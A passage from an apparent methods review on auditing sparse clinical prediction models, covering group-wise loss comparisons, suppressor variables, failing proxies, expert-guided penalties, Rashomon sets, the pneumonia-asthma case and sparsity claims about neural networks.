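Comparing average scores between groups is especially useful for small groups, which the activation pattern tends to understate. If a group makes up a share p of patients, its covariance with the score is p × (1 − p) × the difference in average score between the group and everyone else. Suppose a group makes up 1% of patients and its average score is 1.0 higher than everyone else's, which multiplies the odds of death by 2.7. The covariance is only 0.01, or 0.10 after standardising, so the group would rank far below creatinine.

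A difference in average scores between groups isn't necessarily an error. If patients in one group have worse kidney disease and die more often, an accurate score should be higher for them on average. The auditor has to compare predictions with outcomes to find out whether the score is wrong for either group.

### Restoring the variable and comparing errors by group

The most direct way to find out whether leaving out a variable harms predictions is to put it back, refit the model and test both versions on new patients. The modeller should leave the restored variable unpenalised, or the LASSO may remove it again.

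Researchers often compare the two versions by their log loss, also called cross-entropy loss. For each patient, this is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened. A probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69, and 20% gives 1.61. The average across all patients can hide a much larger change in a small group, so the modeller should also compare averages within groups.

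Chang and colleagues, whose measure of feature density appeared earlier, compared losses by group for two versions of a generalised additive model that builds its curves from many small decision trees. The fuller version goes through the features in turn, so each can contribute. The sparser version always picks the feature that most reduces the error, so a strong feature can absorb the contribution of a weaker one correlated with it.

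Chang and colleagues tested both versions on the Adult data and on COMPAS records of defendants in Broward County, Florida. The fuller and sparser models had almost equal AUCs, at 0.743 and 0.745 on COMPAS and 0.930 and 0.928 on Adult. But the fuller COMPAS model showed clear effects of race and sex, while the sparser one showed little or none. They say there is no easy way to judge which version is closer to the true causes. They prefer the fuller one for audits because it shows people an effect they can investigate.

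The table shows how much higher or lower the loss was than in the fuller model. The last column comes from a separate test that refitted the fuller model without race.

| Data and group | People | Sparser model | Fuller model without race |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, all | 6,172 | +0.49% | +0.10% |
| Black | 3,175 | +0.72% | +0.06% |
| White | 2,103 | −0.02% | −0.01% |
| Other | 343 | +1.45% | +0.31% |
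| Asian | 31 | +6.48% | +6.08% |
| Native American | 11 | −2.26% | +1.39% |
| Adult, all | 32,561 | +5.27% | +0.15% |
| White | 27,816 | +5.17% | +0.02% |
| Black | 3,124 | +5.37% | +0.98% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 1,039 | +5.61% | +0.73% |
| American Indian or Eskimo | 311 | +7.13% | +5.61% |
| Other | 271 | +19.05% | +1.04% |

Chang and colleagues conclude that sparse models can be unfair to minorities, but their most striking figures come from very small groups. The increase in loss for Asian defendants totals about 0.9 across all 31 people. One defendant could account for all of it, if the sparser model gave that person's actual outcome a probability of 20% and the fuller model gave it 50%. The group sizes in the table are for the whole data set, and each test set held 15% of it, or about five Asian defendants. The lower loss for the 11 Native Americans is no more reliable.

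The 19.05% increase in loss for the "Other" group in the Adult data is based on more people, but the percentage overstates the change. The fuller model's loss was only 0.137 for this group, compared with 0.265 overall, so the same absolute increase is a larger percentage for this group. The absolute increase was about 0.026 for this group and 0.014 overall.

Neglecting race can't account for most of that increase, because removing race from the fuller model raised the group's loss by only 1.04%. The sparser model must also have made less use of other features that mattered for these people. For Black defendants, the sparser model's loss was 0.72% higher, but removing race from the fuller model raised their loss by just 0.06%. To measure the effect of one omitted variable, an auditor should therefore restore only that variable instead of comparing two fitting methods.

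The results for sex are more convincing because the groups are larger. When Chang and colleagues removed sex from the fuller model of the Adult data, the loss rose by 5.78% for the 10,771 women and 1.54% for the 21,790 men. The absolute rise was also larger for women, so the difference is not just an effect of comparing percentages.

None of these results are clinical, but small groups create the same difficulty in hospitals. Ferrara argues that common fairness checks often mistake noise for unfairness in small groups and can miss real differences in larger ones. Ferrara proposes using different statistical tests for small and large groups, and stating the smallest difference that each group is big enough to reveal. A hospital can start by calculating the difference in loss between the two models for each patient, then reporting the average and its standard error for each group.

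### Suppressors, the opposite error

A variable that improves the predictions when restored may still be unrelated to the outcome. It may help by cancelling noise in another feature, in which case statisticians call it a suppressor. A suppressor gets a non-zero weight, so someone who reads the formula may wrongly think it is associated with the outcome.

Haufe and colleagues' simplest example has two sensors. The first picks up the brain signal of interest mixed with noise from the heartbeat, and the second picks up only the heartbeat:

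x1 = signal + noise

x2 = noise

The best model subtracts the second sensor's reading from the first's, which leaves only the brain signal. The weights are 1 and −1, so the two sensors look equally important, although the second contains no brain signal.

The activation pattern corrects this impression. Suppose the signal and the noise are independent and each has variance 1. Then x1 has variance 2, x2 has variance 1, and their covariance is 1. The pattern's value is 2 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 1 for x1 and 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0 for x2.

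A suppressor can even have the larger weight. In another of Haufe and colleagues' examples, a model has to tell two conditions apart using two sensors, and only the first sensor differs between them. The first sensor alone correlates with the condition at 0.83, and the second at 0.04. The best linear combination of the two reaches 0.92 by giving the second sensor twice the weight of the first.

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out how popular measures of feature importance behave in such cases. Most of them, including those that remove a feature or shuffle its values, assigned importance to the suppressor. Refitting has the same limit, because restoring x2 to a model that had only x1 would greatly reduce the loss without showing that x2 is associated with the outcome. Wilming and colleagues also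 show that the suppressor's weight depends on how strongly the noise in the two features is correlated and is zero if the noise is uncorrelated, so a suppressor needn't have a large weight.

*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example in which a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Typical blood pressure rises with age, so a model may need age to judge whether a patient's pressure is unusually high. Suppose typical pressure rises by 0.5 mmHg per year of age. If the model gives blood pressure a weight of 0.02 per mmHg, it needs a weight of −0.01 per year of age to cancel the normal rise. A doctor might read the negative weight as evidence that older people are less likely to have the disease, although it is equally common at every age.

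Sparsity doesn't solve this problem. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues accept that a sparse model leaves fewer features to investigate, but any that remain could be suppressors. Removing a suppressor to shorten the model can also create indirect dependence. If the modeller deleted age from the example and left the other weight unchanged, a patient twenty years older would typically have a pressure 10 mmHg higher, and therefore a score 0.2 higher, even though the risk was the same.

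A non-zero weight on a protected attribute such as race may mean that the model uses race to predict the outcome, or that it removes differences related to race from another feature. In the second case, deleting the term would make the score depend more on race, although the formula would look fairer. The auditor needs to calculate how the score varies with race before and after the deletion.

In these examples, the weights still correctly describe how the score depends directly on each input. If the second sensor fails and reads one unit too high, the score falls by one unit, as the weight of −1 implies. But if the patient's heartbeat changes, both sensor readings change and the score stays the same. The weights are the right thing to check to see how a typing error or faulty equipment would affect the score, but they don't show how the score differs between patients whose inputs vary together.

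### When a proxy feature stops working

The invented model can omit creatinine as long as urea reflects kidney function. Bleeding into the gut can raise urea even when the kidneys are normal, because the body digests the blood as protein and produces urea from it. Suppose a patient with such bleeding has urea three standard deviations above the mean but normal kidneys and average values on everything else. Urea adds 3 × 0.45 = 1.35 to the log-odds, which multiplies the predicted odds of death by 3.9 and raises the predicted risk from 7.6% to 24%.

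A bleeding patient may well be in danger, so a higher predicted risk isn't necessarily wrong. But the size of the increase is based on patients in general, in whom high urea usually comes from kidney problems, so it would match the danger from bleeding only by coincidence. The model can also underestimate risk. The liver makes urea, so a patient with severe liver disease may have average urea even when the kidneys are failing. If that patient's creatinine is three standard deviations above the mean, the predicted risk still stays at 7.6% because creatinine has zero weight.

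An overall test of accuracy could easily miss the problem. Suppose 1% of patients have this kind of bleeding and their true risk is 7.6%, but the model predicts 24%. A refitted model that includes creatinine might correct the predictions for these patients and leave the others unchanged. The original model's loss would be 35% higher for the bleeding patients but only about 0.3% higher across the hospital. To detect the error, the modeller would have to test accuracy separately for patients with bleeding, or for everyone whose urea and creatinine disagree.

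Hospital routines can create misleading patterns as well. Chang and colleagues studied records of 24,508 intensive care patients, including a measure of how well the lungs move oxygen into the blood. Staff usually didn't take this measurement in healthier patients, and whoever prepared the data filled in the missing values with the average, 332. Two of the models they examined showed a sharp drop in the risk of death at exactly 332, because that value had become a proxy for a doctor's decision that the patient didn't need the test.

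Such a proxy is likely to fail when the measurement routine changes. If the hospital began measuring everyone, a value of 332 would no longer identify healthier patients, and a model that still lowered its risk estimate for that value would underestimate the risk of patients who had it. The AUC might hardly change, because few patients would have that exact value.

The same records showed dips in risk at systolic blood pressures near 175, 200 and 225. Chang and colleagues think doctors treat patients more aggressively at these thresholds, so patients just above a threshold do better than those just below it. If doctors adopted different thresholds, the dips learned from these records would be in the wrong places. A logistic regression with one weight for blood pressure couldn't reproduce the dips.

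A hospital should repeat the covariance test after it starts using a model, especially when a laboratory or record system changes. Suppose the correlation between urea and creatinine falls from 0.8 to 0.5 while urea varies as much as before. The score's covariance with creatinine would fall from 0.36 to 0.225, even though the weights stayed the same. The hospital could then check whether predictions had worsened for patients with kidney disease, without waiting for enough deaths to show it in the overall figures.

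### A care-management algorithm that left out race

A score can harm a group even when it barely differs between groups. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra help with complex health needs. The algorithm didn't use race as an input. It predicted the cost of a patient's care, which its users treated as a measure of how ill the patient would be.

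Because Black patients have less access to care, the American health system spends less on them than on equally ill White patients. An accurate prediction of cost therefore underestimates how much help Black patients need. Obermeyer and colleagues compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital, where anyone above the 97th percentile of the score automatically qualified for the programme. At that cut-off, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

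The researchers then simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. This raised the share of Black patients among those who automatically qualified from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Tests for indirect dependence on race might have found very little. The average score was at the 52nd percentile for Black patients and the 50th for White patients, so it would have been hard to predict a patient's race from the score. But Black patients had 58% more active chronic conditions on average (1.90 compared with 1.20), while their care cost only 12% more. The scores were similar because the algorithm predicted cost, and that similarity was a sign of the problem because the two groups differed so much in health.

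Restoring race and comparing losses would also have missed this if the auditor had measured the loss against cost. The comparison has to use a measure of health, such as the number of chronic conditions among patients with the same score. Adding race to the inputs could have made the selection worse, because a model fitted to cost might have learned that Black patients cost less than equally ill White patients and lowered Black patients' scores further.

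## Choosing among correlated features with clinical knowledge

An auditor who finds that a model uses urea as a proxy for creatinine may want it to use creatinine instead, or both. The LASSO's choice between correlated features often depends on chance variation in the sample, and clinicians may have better grounds for choosing. For example, they know that creatinine is a more reliable indicator of kidney function than urea when a patient might be bleeding into the gut.

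### Sharing weight with the elastic net

The elastic net combines the LASSO and ridge penalties. In the version with equal mixing, the penalty is:

½ × (sum of absolute weights) + ¼ × (sum of squared weights)

Suppose the weights of two identical features must sum to 1. The elastic net penalty is 0.50 + 0.25 = 0.75 if one feature gets all the weight, and 0.50 + 0.125 = 0.625 if the two share it equally. The elastic net therefore splits the weight, whereas the LASSO penalty is the same either way. The elastic net can still set the weights of weak features to exactly zero.

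The elastic net divides weight much less evenly between features that are similar but not identical. In the earlier blood-count example, where the two features correlate at 0.9, it gives white-cell count a weight of 0.17 and neutrophil count 0.02 if the LASSO part of the penalty is as strong as before. A reader can now see that both counts are in the model, but might still conclude that one matters nearly eight times as much as the other.

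The elastic net also tends to select more features than the LASSO, as it did in Fridgeirsson and colleagues' comparison, and it doesn't account for which features clinicians would expect to see.

### A penalty that favours recognised features

Wang and colleagues designed a penalty that does use this information. They call a linear model credible if, among correlated features that predict the outcome, it puts its weight on those experts already recognise, and if it is about as accurate as models fitted with other penalties. Their expert yielded estimates (EYE) penalty requires a list of recognised features. If U is the sum of the absolute weights on unlisted features, and K² is the sum of the squared weights on listed ones, the penalty is:

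U + √(U² + K²)

The table shows the value of each penalty when two identical features, only one of which is on the list, have a total weight of 1.

| Penalty | All on the listed feature | All on the other | Split equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| LASSO | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Elastic net, equal mixing | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.625 |
| EYE | 1 | 2 | 1.21 |

If only one of the two features is on the list, EYE puts all the weight on it. If both are, EYE splits the weight equally, because that gives a penalty of 0.71 instead of the 1 for putting it all on one feature. If neither is, the penalty is 2 however the weight is split, and the choice is as arbitrary as with the LASSO.

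A simpler idea would be to apply a ridge penalty to the listed features and a LASSO penalty to the rest. Wang and colleagues considered this but found that the preference for listed features then depends on the size of the weights. Suppose the penalty is half the squared weight on a listed feature plus the absolute weight on its unlisted twin. If the total weight is 1, the penalty is 0.5 with all of it on the listed feature and 1 with all of it on the twin. If the total weight is 4, those penalties become 8 and 4, and the penalty is smallest with 1 on the listed feature and 3 on the twin. With EYE, doubling every weight doubles the penalty, so the preference stays the same.

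The preference for listed features is deliberately mild. Moving 0.01 of the weight from the listed feature to its twin raises the EYE penalty from 1 to only 1.00005, so an unlisted feature that adds a little information can still get some weight. In the blood-count example, if neutrophil count is listed and white-cell count isn't, EYE with a penalty strength of 0.10 gives them weights of 0.14 and 0.05, compared with 0 and 0.21 under the LASSO.

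### Testing EYE on simulated and hospital data

Wang and colleagues first simulated 100 data sets, each with about ten groups of roughly 20 features that correlated at 0.95 within a group. They scored how far each model's weights departed from the intended pattern. The average was 0.44 for EYE and 2.48 for the LASSO, and both had an AUC of 0.90. They conclude that EYE can recover from experts' mistakes, but the simulation covered only one kind of mistake, in which experts list features from a group with almost no effect on the outcome. Within each group, the simulation always gave the true weights to the listed features, so the experts were never wrong about which of several correlated features mattered.

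The hospital data came from the infection and intensive care tasks described earlier. The infection records covered 143,602 hospitalisations, 1.09% of which led to a positive test. The list contained 264 of the 4,739 features for that task and 16 of the 130 for predicting death in intensive care. Those 16 were age and the 15 measurements in an older severity score.

The researchers measured agreement with the list by average precision. They ranked the features by absolute weight. For each feature on the list, they calculated what share of the features ranked at or above it were on the list, then averaged these shares. If two of four features are on the list and they rank first and fourth, the shares are 1/1 and 2/4, and the average precision is 0.75.

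| Method | Infection: average precision | Infection: AUC | Death: average precision | Death: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EYE | 0.204 | 0.753 | 0.671 | 0.815 |
| LASSO | 0.032 | 0.760 | 0.131 | 0.823 |
| Weighted LASSO | 0.033 | 0.764 | 0.300 | 0.810 |
| Elastic net | 0.031 | 0.754 | 0.153 | 0.818 |
| EYE with a shuffled list | 0.031 | 0.748 | 0.589 | 0.792 |
| Listed features only | 1 | 0.598 | 1 | 0.754 |

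Weighted LASSO penalises unlisted features up to three times as heavily as listed ones. It had little effect on agreement in the infection task, where EYE's agreement score was about six times as high as any other penalty's. EYE's AUC was slightly below the LASSO's on both tasks. Using only the listed features gives perfect agreement by definition but makes predictions much less accurate, especially for infection, so a hospital shouldn't simply drop every feature its experts don't recognise.

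The LASSO's scores are surprisingly low, below the average precision that a random ranking of the features would give (about 0.06 for infection and 0.15 for death). Its 0.032 for infection is close to the lowest possible score, just under 0.03. Wang and colleagues don't explain these low scores. Average precision depends on the order of all 4,739 features, including thousands with near-zero weights whose order means little to a reader. Also counting how many of the experts' listed features have weights above the cut-off would show whether the part of the model a reader sees agrees with the experts.

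### Agreement with a random list

The most informative row in the table is for the shuffled list, where Wang and colleagues randomly reassigned which features counted as recognised and refitted the model. On the intensive care data, the average precision was still 0.589, compared with 0.671 for the real list. They suspect that the listed and unlisted features were so correlated that either set could predict death.

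What this figure means depends on which list they scored the model against, which they don't state outright. Their definition compares the weights with whatever list the penalty used, which here would be the shuffled one. Their comments also suggest this, because they take the low score for infection as a sign that a wrong list doesn't badly bias EYE, and that makes sense only if the score measures agreement with the wrong list. If they had used the real list instead, it's unclear how a shuffled list containing only about two of the 16 real risk factors could have raised agreement from the LASSO's 0.131 to 0.589.

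If the score does refer to the shuffled list, the penalty produced almost as much agreement with 16 arbitrary features as with 16 chosen by experts, so the 0.671 is weak evidence that the experts were right about intensive care. A doctor who saw the familiar risk factors at the top of that model might take them as independent confirmation, but the modeller designed the penalty to put them there.

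The infection data give the expert list more support. The same penalty reached 0.204 with the real list and only 0.031 with the shuffled one, so the data must have supported the real risk factors more than arbitrary ones. A modeller could make this comparison routine by refitting with, say, 200 random lists of the same length and reporting where the real list's score falls among them. Even a clear result would show only that the listed features carry information about the outcome, not that they are better choices than unlisted features carrying the same information.

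Wang and colleagues also prefer recognised features because correlations can break over time, and a feature known to affect the outcome may be more robust. This is plausible, and the example of urea and bleeding shows how it could happen. But when they fitted their infection models to five years of data and tested them on the following year, EYE did no better than the LASSO. One year at one hospital may bring too little change to reveal a benefit.

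They also suggest using the list for other purposes, such as favouring features that doctors can act on. The list would then record what the hospital wants from the model, and nobody would be tempted to read the model's agreement with it as a medical finding.

### Keeping or dropping features in groups

Clinicians may find it easier to say which features belong together than which one is best. With group selection, a model keeps or drops each group as a whole, so urea and creatinine could enter together as measures of kidney function. This avoids a weakness of stability selection, which can reject every member of a correlated group because different refits select different members and none is selected often enough. *Accept-Reject Lasso* (2025) addresses the same weakness without fixed groups, by checking how often correlated features appear together in models fitted to different subsets of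 the data.

Luo, Li and Cao (2026), in *GRASP*, combine groups with a measure of importance. They first fit a model made of many decision trees and calculate Shapley values, which divide each prediction into contributions from the individual features. They average the size of these contributions within each group. Then they fit a logistic regression with the penalty:

λ × sum over groups of [group's factor × √(sum of squared weights in the group)]

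More important groups get a smaller factor. The square root makes the penalty act on whole groups. If urea and creatinine form a group and need a total weight of 0.45, the square root comes to 0.45 when all the weight is on urea and 0.32 when it is split equally. Once a group is in the model, the penalty therefore favors spreading the weight across its members, so a reader can see them all.

Luo and colleagues predicted death from any cause in an American health survey and tested the selected features on 15,082 people in UK Biobank, a large British research database. GRASP kept 23 features, compared with 44 for the LASSO, and its selections overlapped more between refits (0.593 against 0.382 on a scale that adjusts for chance). A logistic regression using GRASP's features was right for 78.3% of people in the survey and 75.5% in UK Biobank, compared with 78.6% and 75.2% using the LASSO's.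 Accuracy is a poor test here because a model that predicted survival for everyone in the survey would have been right for 87.8%. The researchers don't report AUCs.

They also argue that GRASP's features are the easiest to interpret, based on its results for lactate dehydrogenase, an enzyme that leaks from damaged cells. The enzyme's estimated effect changed direction at 168.8 units per litre with GRASP and 144.7 with the LASSO, which puts GRASP nearer to a published clinical cut-off of 315. But neither figure is close to 315, and that cut-off comes from intensive care patients with heart failure, so the comparison is weak evidence of interpretability.

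Luo and colleagues give no rule for forming the groups, which is the main practical gap. Urea could be grouped with creatinine under kidney function or with albumin under nutrition, and the choice might determine whether the model keeps urea. A hospital that uses group selection should have clinicians define the groups before anyone sees the results. It should also expect to pay for every test in each group the model keeps.

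### Listing what could replace each feature

A modeller can also keep the features the LASSO selected and report possible alternatives to each. Hara and Maehara (2016), in *Finding Alternate Features in Lasso*, remove one selected feature, hold the other weights fixed, and fit a weight for one unselected feature in its place. If that weight isn't zero, the unselected feature is an alternative. Its score is how much the swap worsens the LASSO objective, so a low score means a close substitute.

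In the blood-count example, removing white-cell count without replacing it worsens the objective by 0.022. Replacing it with neutrophil count, at a weight of 0.18, worsens the objective by only 0.006. A report could show "or neutrophil count" beside white-cell count, which would stop a clinician from concluding that neutrophils don't matter.

Checking every possible swap would be slow in a large model, but a quick test of the fit's slope rules out most of them. In one of Hara and Maehara's examples, the LASSO had selected 39 of 11,648 features, which allowed about 450,000 swaps. The test left only 53 to calculate.

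The alternatives can also show what a selected feature stands for. Hara and Maehara trained a model to tell messages in a medical newsgroup from messages in one about space. It selected the word "gordon", which has no obvious connection to either subject. The closest alternatives included "banks", "skepticism" and "shameful", and all of the top twelve came from the signature of Gordon Banks, a frequent contributor to the medical group. The model had learned to recognise his messages, so it might do badly on messages by anyone else. A hospital model could similarly rely on a ward code or a form that only one department uses, and that department's other codes would then appear as alternatives.

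The method replaces only one feature at a time, so it could miss that height and body weight together can replace body mass index. Hara and Maehara also don't settle what makes an alternative a true one. A close substitute in the data may have no medical connection with the feature it replaces, so a clinician still has to review the list.

### The range of equally accurate models

Swapping single features explores only a small part of the possible feature sets. *Multiple Equivalent Solutions for the Lasso* (2017) notes that several sets of features may be statistically indistinguishable in a limited sample, even if one would be best with unlimited data. Real applications usually have too many nearly optimal solutions to list, so *Convex Hull Approximation of Nearly Optimal Lasso Solutions* (2018) looks for a few that differ as much as possible.

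Researchers call a collection of about equally accurate models a Rashomon set. Models in the set can give very different predictions for the same person. Two models that each misclassify 10% of people can disagree about as many as 20%, because they may make their errors on different people.

Langlade, Ferry and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Sparsity within Rashomon sets*, find the extremes of such a set without listing its members. They limit a score's error and its number of non-zero whole-number weights, then search for the scores that most favour each of two groups. They set the extra error allowed as a share of the gap in error between the best score and always predicting the more common outcome. If these were wrong 15% and 25% of the time, a 20% tolerance would admit scores wrong up to 17% of the time.

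None of their data are clinical. For one task, predicting which credit card customers in Taiwan would default, the table gives the percentage of men the model flags minus the percentage of women. A negative number means the model flags a larger percentage of women.

| Tolerance | Up to 15 weights | Up to 9 weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | −16.0 to +5.9 | No such model |
| 5% | −18.5 to +7.7 | −9.8 to −1.7 |
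| 10% | −21.5 to +12.0 | −12.4 to −0.9 |
| 20% | −23.6 to +13.7 | −17.6 to +5.3 |

With 15 weights, a modeller could choose a score that flags either women or men more often and lose almost no accuracy. With nine weights the range is narrower, and for the 5% and 10% tolerances it lies entirely below zero. Langlade and colleagues conclude that any score this short and accurate will flag women more often.

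That conclusion is too strong. The figures are averages over five training samples of 500 people each, and the upper limits for the 5% and 10% tolerances had a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points across samples. With an average of −0.9 and that much variation, a nine-weight score that flagged men more often must have been possible in some samples. The method's guarantee also applies only to the people in the training sample.

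The claim that limiting the number of weights narrows the choice of scores is well supported, since a limit can only remove options. Its effect on fairness depends on how fairness is measured. On American income data, every score with fewer than 20 weights and a tolerance of 20% predicted high incomes more often for men than for women. But among people who had high incomes, some scores of every length favoured women.

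A hospital could adapt the search to clinical questions, such as whether any nine-weight score within the tolerance can omit urea, or how closely such scores must be associated with ethnicity. If a suitable score exists, the hospital can't claim that accuracy required its current one. The search needs a lot of computation, though. Langlade and colleagues used only 500 records per sample and allowed an hour for each run, and it took up to five rounds for every search to finish.

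### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

Sometimes clinicians recognise a feature but are surprised by the sign of its weight. In the mid-1990s, an American project compared ways to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) report in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that one system learned a rule that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the project's doctors thought this pattern was probably real. Patients with both conditions usually went straight to hospital, often to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients.

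A model that used this pattern to decide admissions could send home the patients who most needed treatment. The project's neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one data set compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. But nobody could check what else the networks had learned, so the researchers chose logistic regression for use with patients. The logistic regression model had also learned that asthma lowered the risk, but the researchers could see the negative weight and change it to zero or a positive number.

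Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a generalised additive model to records of 14,199 patients from the same project and found the asthma effect again. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, and the researchers suspect the same cause. They propose investigating such terms, then deleting or redrawing them.

Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, advises keeping suspect features such as asthma in the data during fitting, because correlated features can absorb the effect of a missing one. The advice is to "let model become as biased as it can be" and then edit the terms. Caruana (2017), in *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling*, gave similar advice and extended the argument to bias by race and gender.

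The pneumonia records also include wheezing. Suppose 10% of patients without asthma die, and better care lowers the log-odds of death by 0.6 for those with asthma, so that 5.7% of them die. Wheezing itself does not affect the risk, but half of the wheezing patients have asthma, compared with 5% of the others. If the modeller drops asthma and refits, wheezing gets a weight of about −0.24. The model now underestimates the risk of everyone who wheezes, including those without asthma, and asthma no longer appears in the formula. If the modeller instead fits the model with asthma included and then sets asthma's weight to zero, wheezing keeps its correct weight of zero.

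This works only if the fit assigns the effect to the right term. A LASSO might give the negative weight to wheezing and none to asthma, so the asthma term would show nothing suspicious to edit. Caruana's advice therefore includes fitting the first model to all available features, without selection. If a sparse penalty is unavoidable, the modeller can leave the suspect feature unpenalised and check the terms correlated with it. In the pneumonia model, correcting only asthma would still have left a doubtful protective effect for chronic lung disease.

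EYE wouldn't catch the problem either, because its penalty depends only on the size of each weight and not on its sign. Doctors regard asthma as a serious risk factor, so it would be on the list, but the model could still treat it as lowering the risk. Average precision also ignores the sign, so such a model could score perfect agreement with the experts. The experts should therefore supply the expected sign for each listed feature, and a reviewer should check the model's signs against them.

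A modeller who edits a term must also choose its new value. Setting the weight to zero gives patients with asthma the same predicted risk as otherwise similar patients without it, although the doctors thought asthma raised the risk. The modeller can't estimate the right weight from the records, which mostly show outcomes for patients who received intensive treatment, and withholding that treatment to find out would be unethical. The modeller has to rely on clinical judgement or outside evidence, and should label the chosen weight as an assumption.

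The effect of deleting a term also depends on how the software centers it. In Caruana and colleagues' model, each term averages zero across patients, so deleting one leaves the average score unchanged. If 10% of patients have asthma and it lowers the log-odds by 0.6, the term is −0.54 for them and +0.06 for everyone else. Deleting it raises the scores of patients with asthma by 0.54, but it also lowers everyone else's by 0.06, although nothing was wrong with their predictions. Setting the term to +0.06 for all patients removes the asthma effect without changing the scores of patients who don't have asthma.

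The corrected model will probably look less accurate on the test data, because the patients with asthma in it received the same intensive treatment and survived. Caruana notes that the original model suits a health insurer, which needs to predict outcomes under current care. A lower AUC on such records is not a reason to undo the correction when the model is used for admission decisions.

Keeping race in the model during fitting and then setting its term to zero stops other features from absorbing its effect. The score can still correlate with race through features that differ between groups, so the auditor should recalculate the score's covariance with race after the term is zeroed.

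Someone who needs a bedside score can still follow Caruana's advice by first fitting a full model and correcting it with clinicians, then fitting the short score to the corrected model's predictions. A score fitted to the recorded deaths instead could relearn the asthma effect through wheezing.

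## Judging sparsity claims about neural networks

A neural network calculates its prediction in layers. Each neuron in a layer adds up weighted outputs from the layer before and passes the total through a simple function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. In the invented model, urea's weight of 0.45 fully describes how the score depends directly on urea. In a network, urea can affect the predicted risk through thousands of routes, and a single weight on one of them has no clinical meaning by itself. A developer who calls a network sparse could mean any of three things.

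| What is sparse | What the developer counts | What a small count can show |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Measurements selected for one patient | Which measurements entered the final calculation |
| Internal weights | Non-zero connections in the whole network | Which parts of the network can affect each other directly |
| Internal features | Features active for one input | What the network represents at that moment, if each feature matches one concept |

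A network can be sparse in one of these ways and dense in the others, so an auditor should first ask what the developer counted.

### Selecting different inputs for each patient

The LASSO drops the same features for everyone. Yang, Lindenbaum and Kluger (2021), in *Locally Sparse Neural Networks for Tabular Biomedical Data*, built a model that selects features separately for each patient, because different measurements may matter for different people. One network, the gating network, reads all of a patient's measurements and calculates a number μ between −1 and 1 for each. That number sets a gate:

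gate = max(0, min(1, 0.5 + μ + noise))

The model multiplies each measurement by its gate and passes the results to a second network, which makes the prediction and can be as simple as a weighted sum. Without noise, a μ of −0.7 closes the gate, 0.2 lets through 70% of the measurement, and 0.5 or more opens the gate fully. The random noise during training tends to push gates fully open or fully closed, and the modeller removes it when the model is in use.

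Training penalises the expected number of open gates. A second penalty applies when similar patients have different gates, and the modeller defines what counts as similar.

On a colon data set with 2,000 features, the version with a weighted sum classified 83.9% of test samples correctly and used a median of 7 features per sample. The LASSO classified 81.5% correctly and used 24. Each test set held only 13 samples, so the gap in accuracy is less than one sample. Yang and colleagues also predicted survival in an American breast cancer registry, where the model selected age and tumour size for 57.2% of patients and a lymph-node ratio alone for 1.2%.

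The gating network takes every measurement as input before it closes any gates, so a doctor would be wrong to conclude that only age and tumour size affected the prediction for the first group. Changing an unselected measurement can open or close other gates and so change the prediction. Unlike creatinine's zero weight in the invented model, a closed gate does not rule out direct dependence on the measurement.

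A model can encode its prediction in which features its gates select. Yang and colleagues suspect this of a rival method, TabNet, which classified images of handwritten digits accurately while selecting several blank pixels. Their own model may do the same. On a data set with four classes and 5,748 features, its more flexible version classified 90% of test samples correctly with a median of one feature per sample. Much of the information it used to classify each sample probably came from which feature it selected. An auditor can check for this by changing the unselected measurements within realistic limits and seeing whether the prediction changes.

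Correlated inputs make the selection ambiguous, as in the LASSO, but here the selected test can also vary between patients. If urea and creatinine were interchangeable, the model might select urea for one patient and creatinine for another who is almost identical. The penalty for differing gates discourages this, because the squared differences between the two patients' gates add up to 2 if the model selects different tests and 0 if it selects the same one. But the sum is 0 whichever test they share, so the choice is still arbitrary, and a second training run could reverse it.

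The covariance test described earlier works for these models too, but it is more likely to miss something, because networks can learn curved relationships.

### Sparse attention in text classifiers

Before these models, researchers had tried a similar idea on text. Many language networks have a step called attention, which combines internal representations of the words in a text using weights that add up to 1. Some researchers changed this step to make most of the weights exactly zero, hoping that a reader could then see which few words had led to a decision.

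In *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021) found no support for the claim that sparse attention makes a model more interpretable. They tested it on three tasks, two that involved judging whether a review was positive and one that involved identifying the topic of a message. Attention weights apply to internal representations, each of which already mixes information from many words, so a zero at the position of the word "terrible" doesn't show that the classifier ignored it.

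Meister and colleagues measured this mixing on a scale from 0, where only one word influences a representation, to 1, where all words influence it equally. For one type of network on film reviews, the average was 0.71 with ordinary attention and 0.72 with sparse attention. On the same reviews, as they made attention sparser, the attention weights agreed less with other measures of each word's influence. They caution that those other measures aren't a ground truth, and they cite a 2020 study in which sparse attention made explanations more useful. More recent work has made the network's own weights sparse and tested the explanations by switching off parts of the network.

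### Transformers with mostly zero weights

In a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, nearly all weights are normally non-zero, and one neuron often responds to many unrelated things. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers on Python code. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each layer's tables of weights and set the rest to zero. They gradually kept fewer weights, starting from all of them and ending with about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. This resembles the iterative hard thresholding that Fridgeirsson and colleagues used for logistic regression. The zeros are exact, so nobody has to choose a cut-off below which a weight counts as zero.

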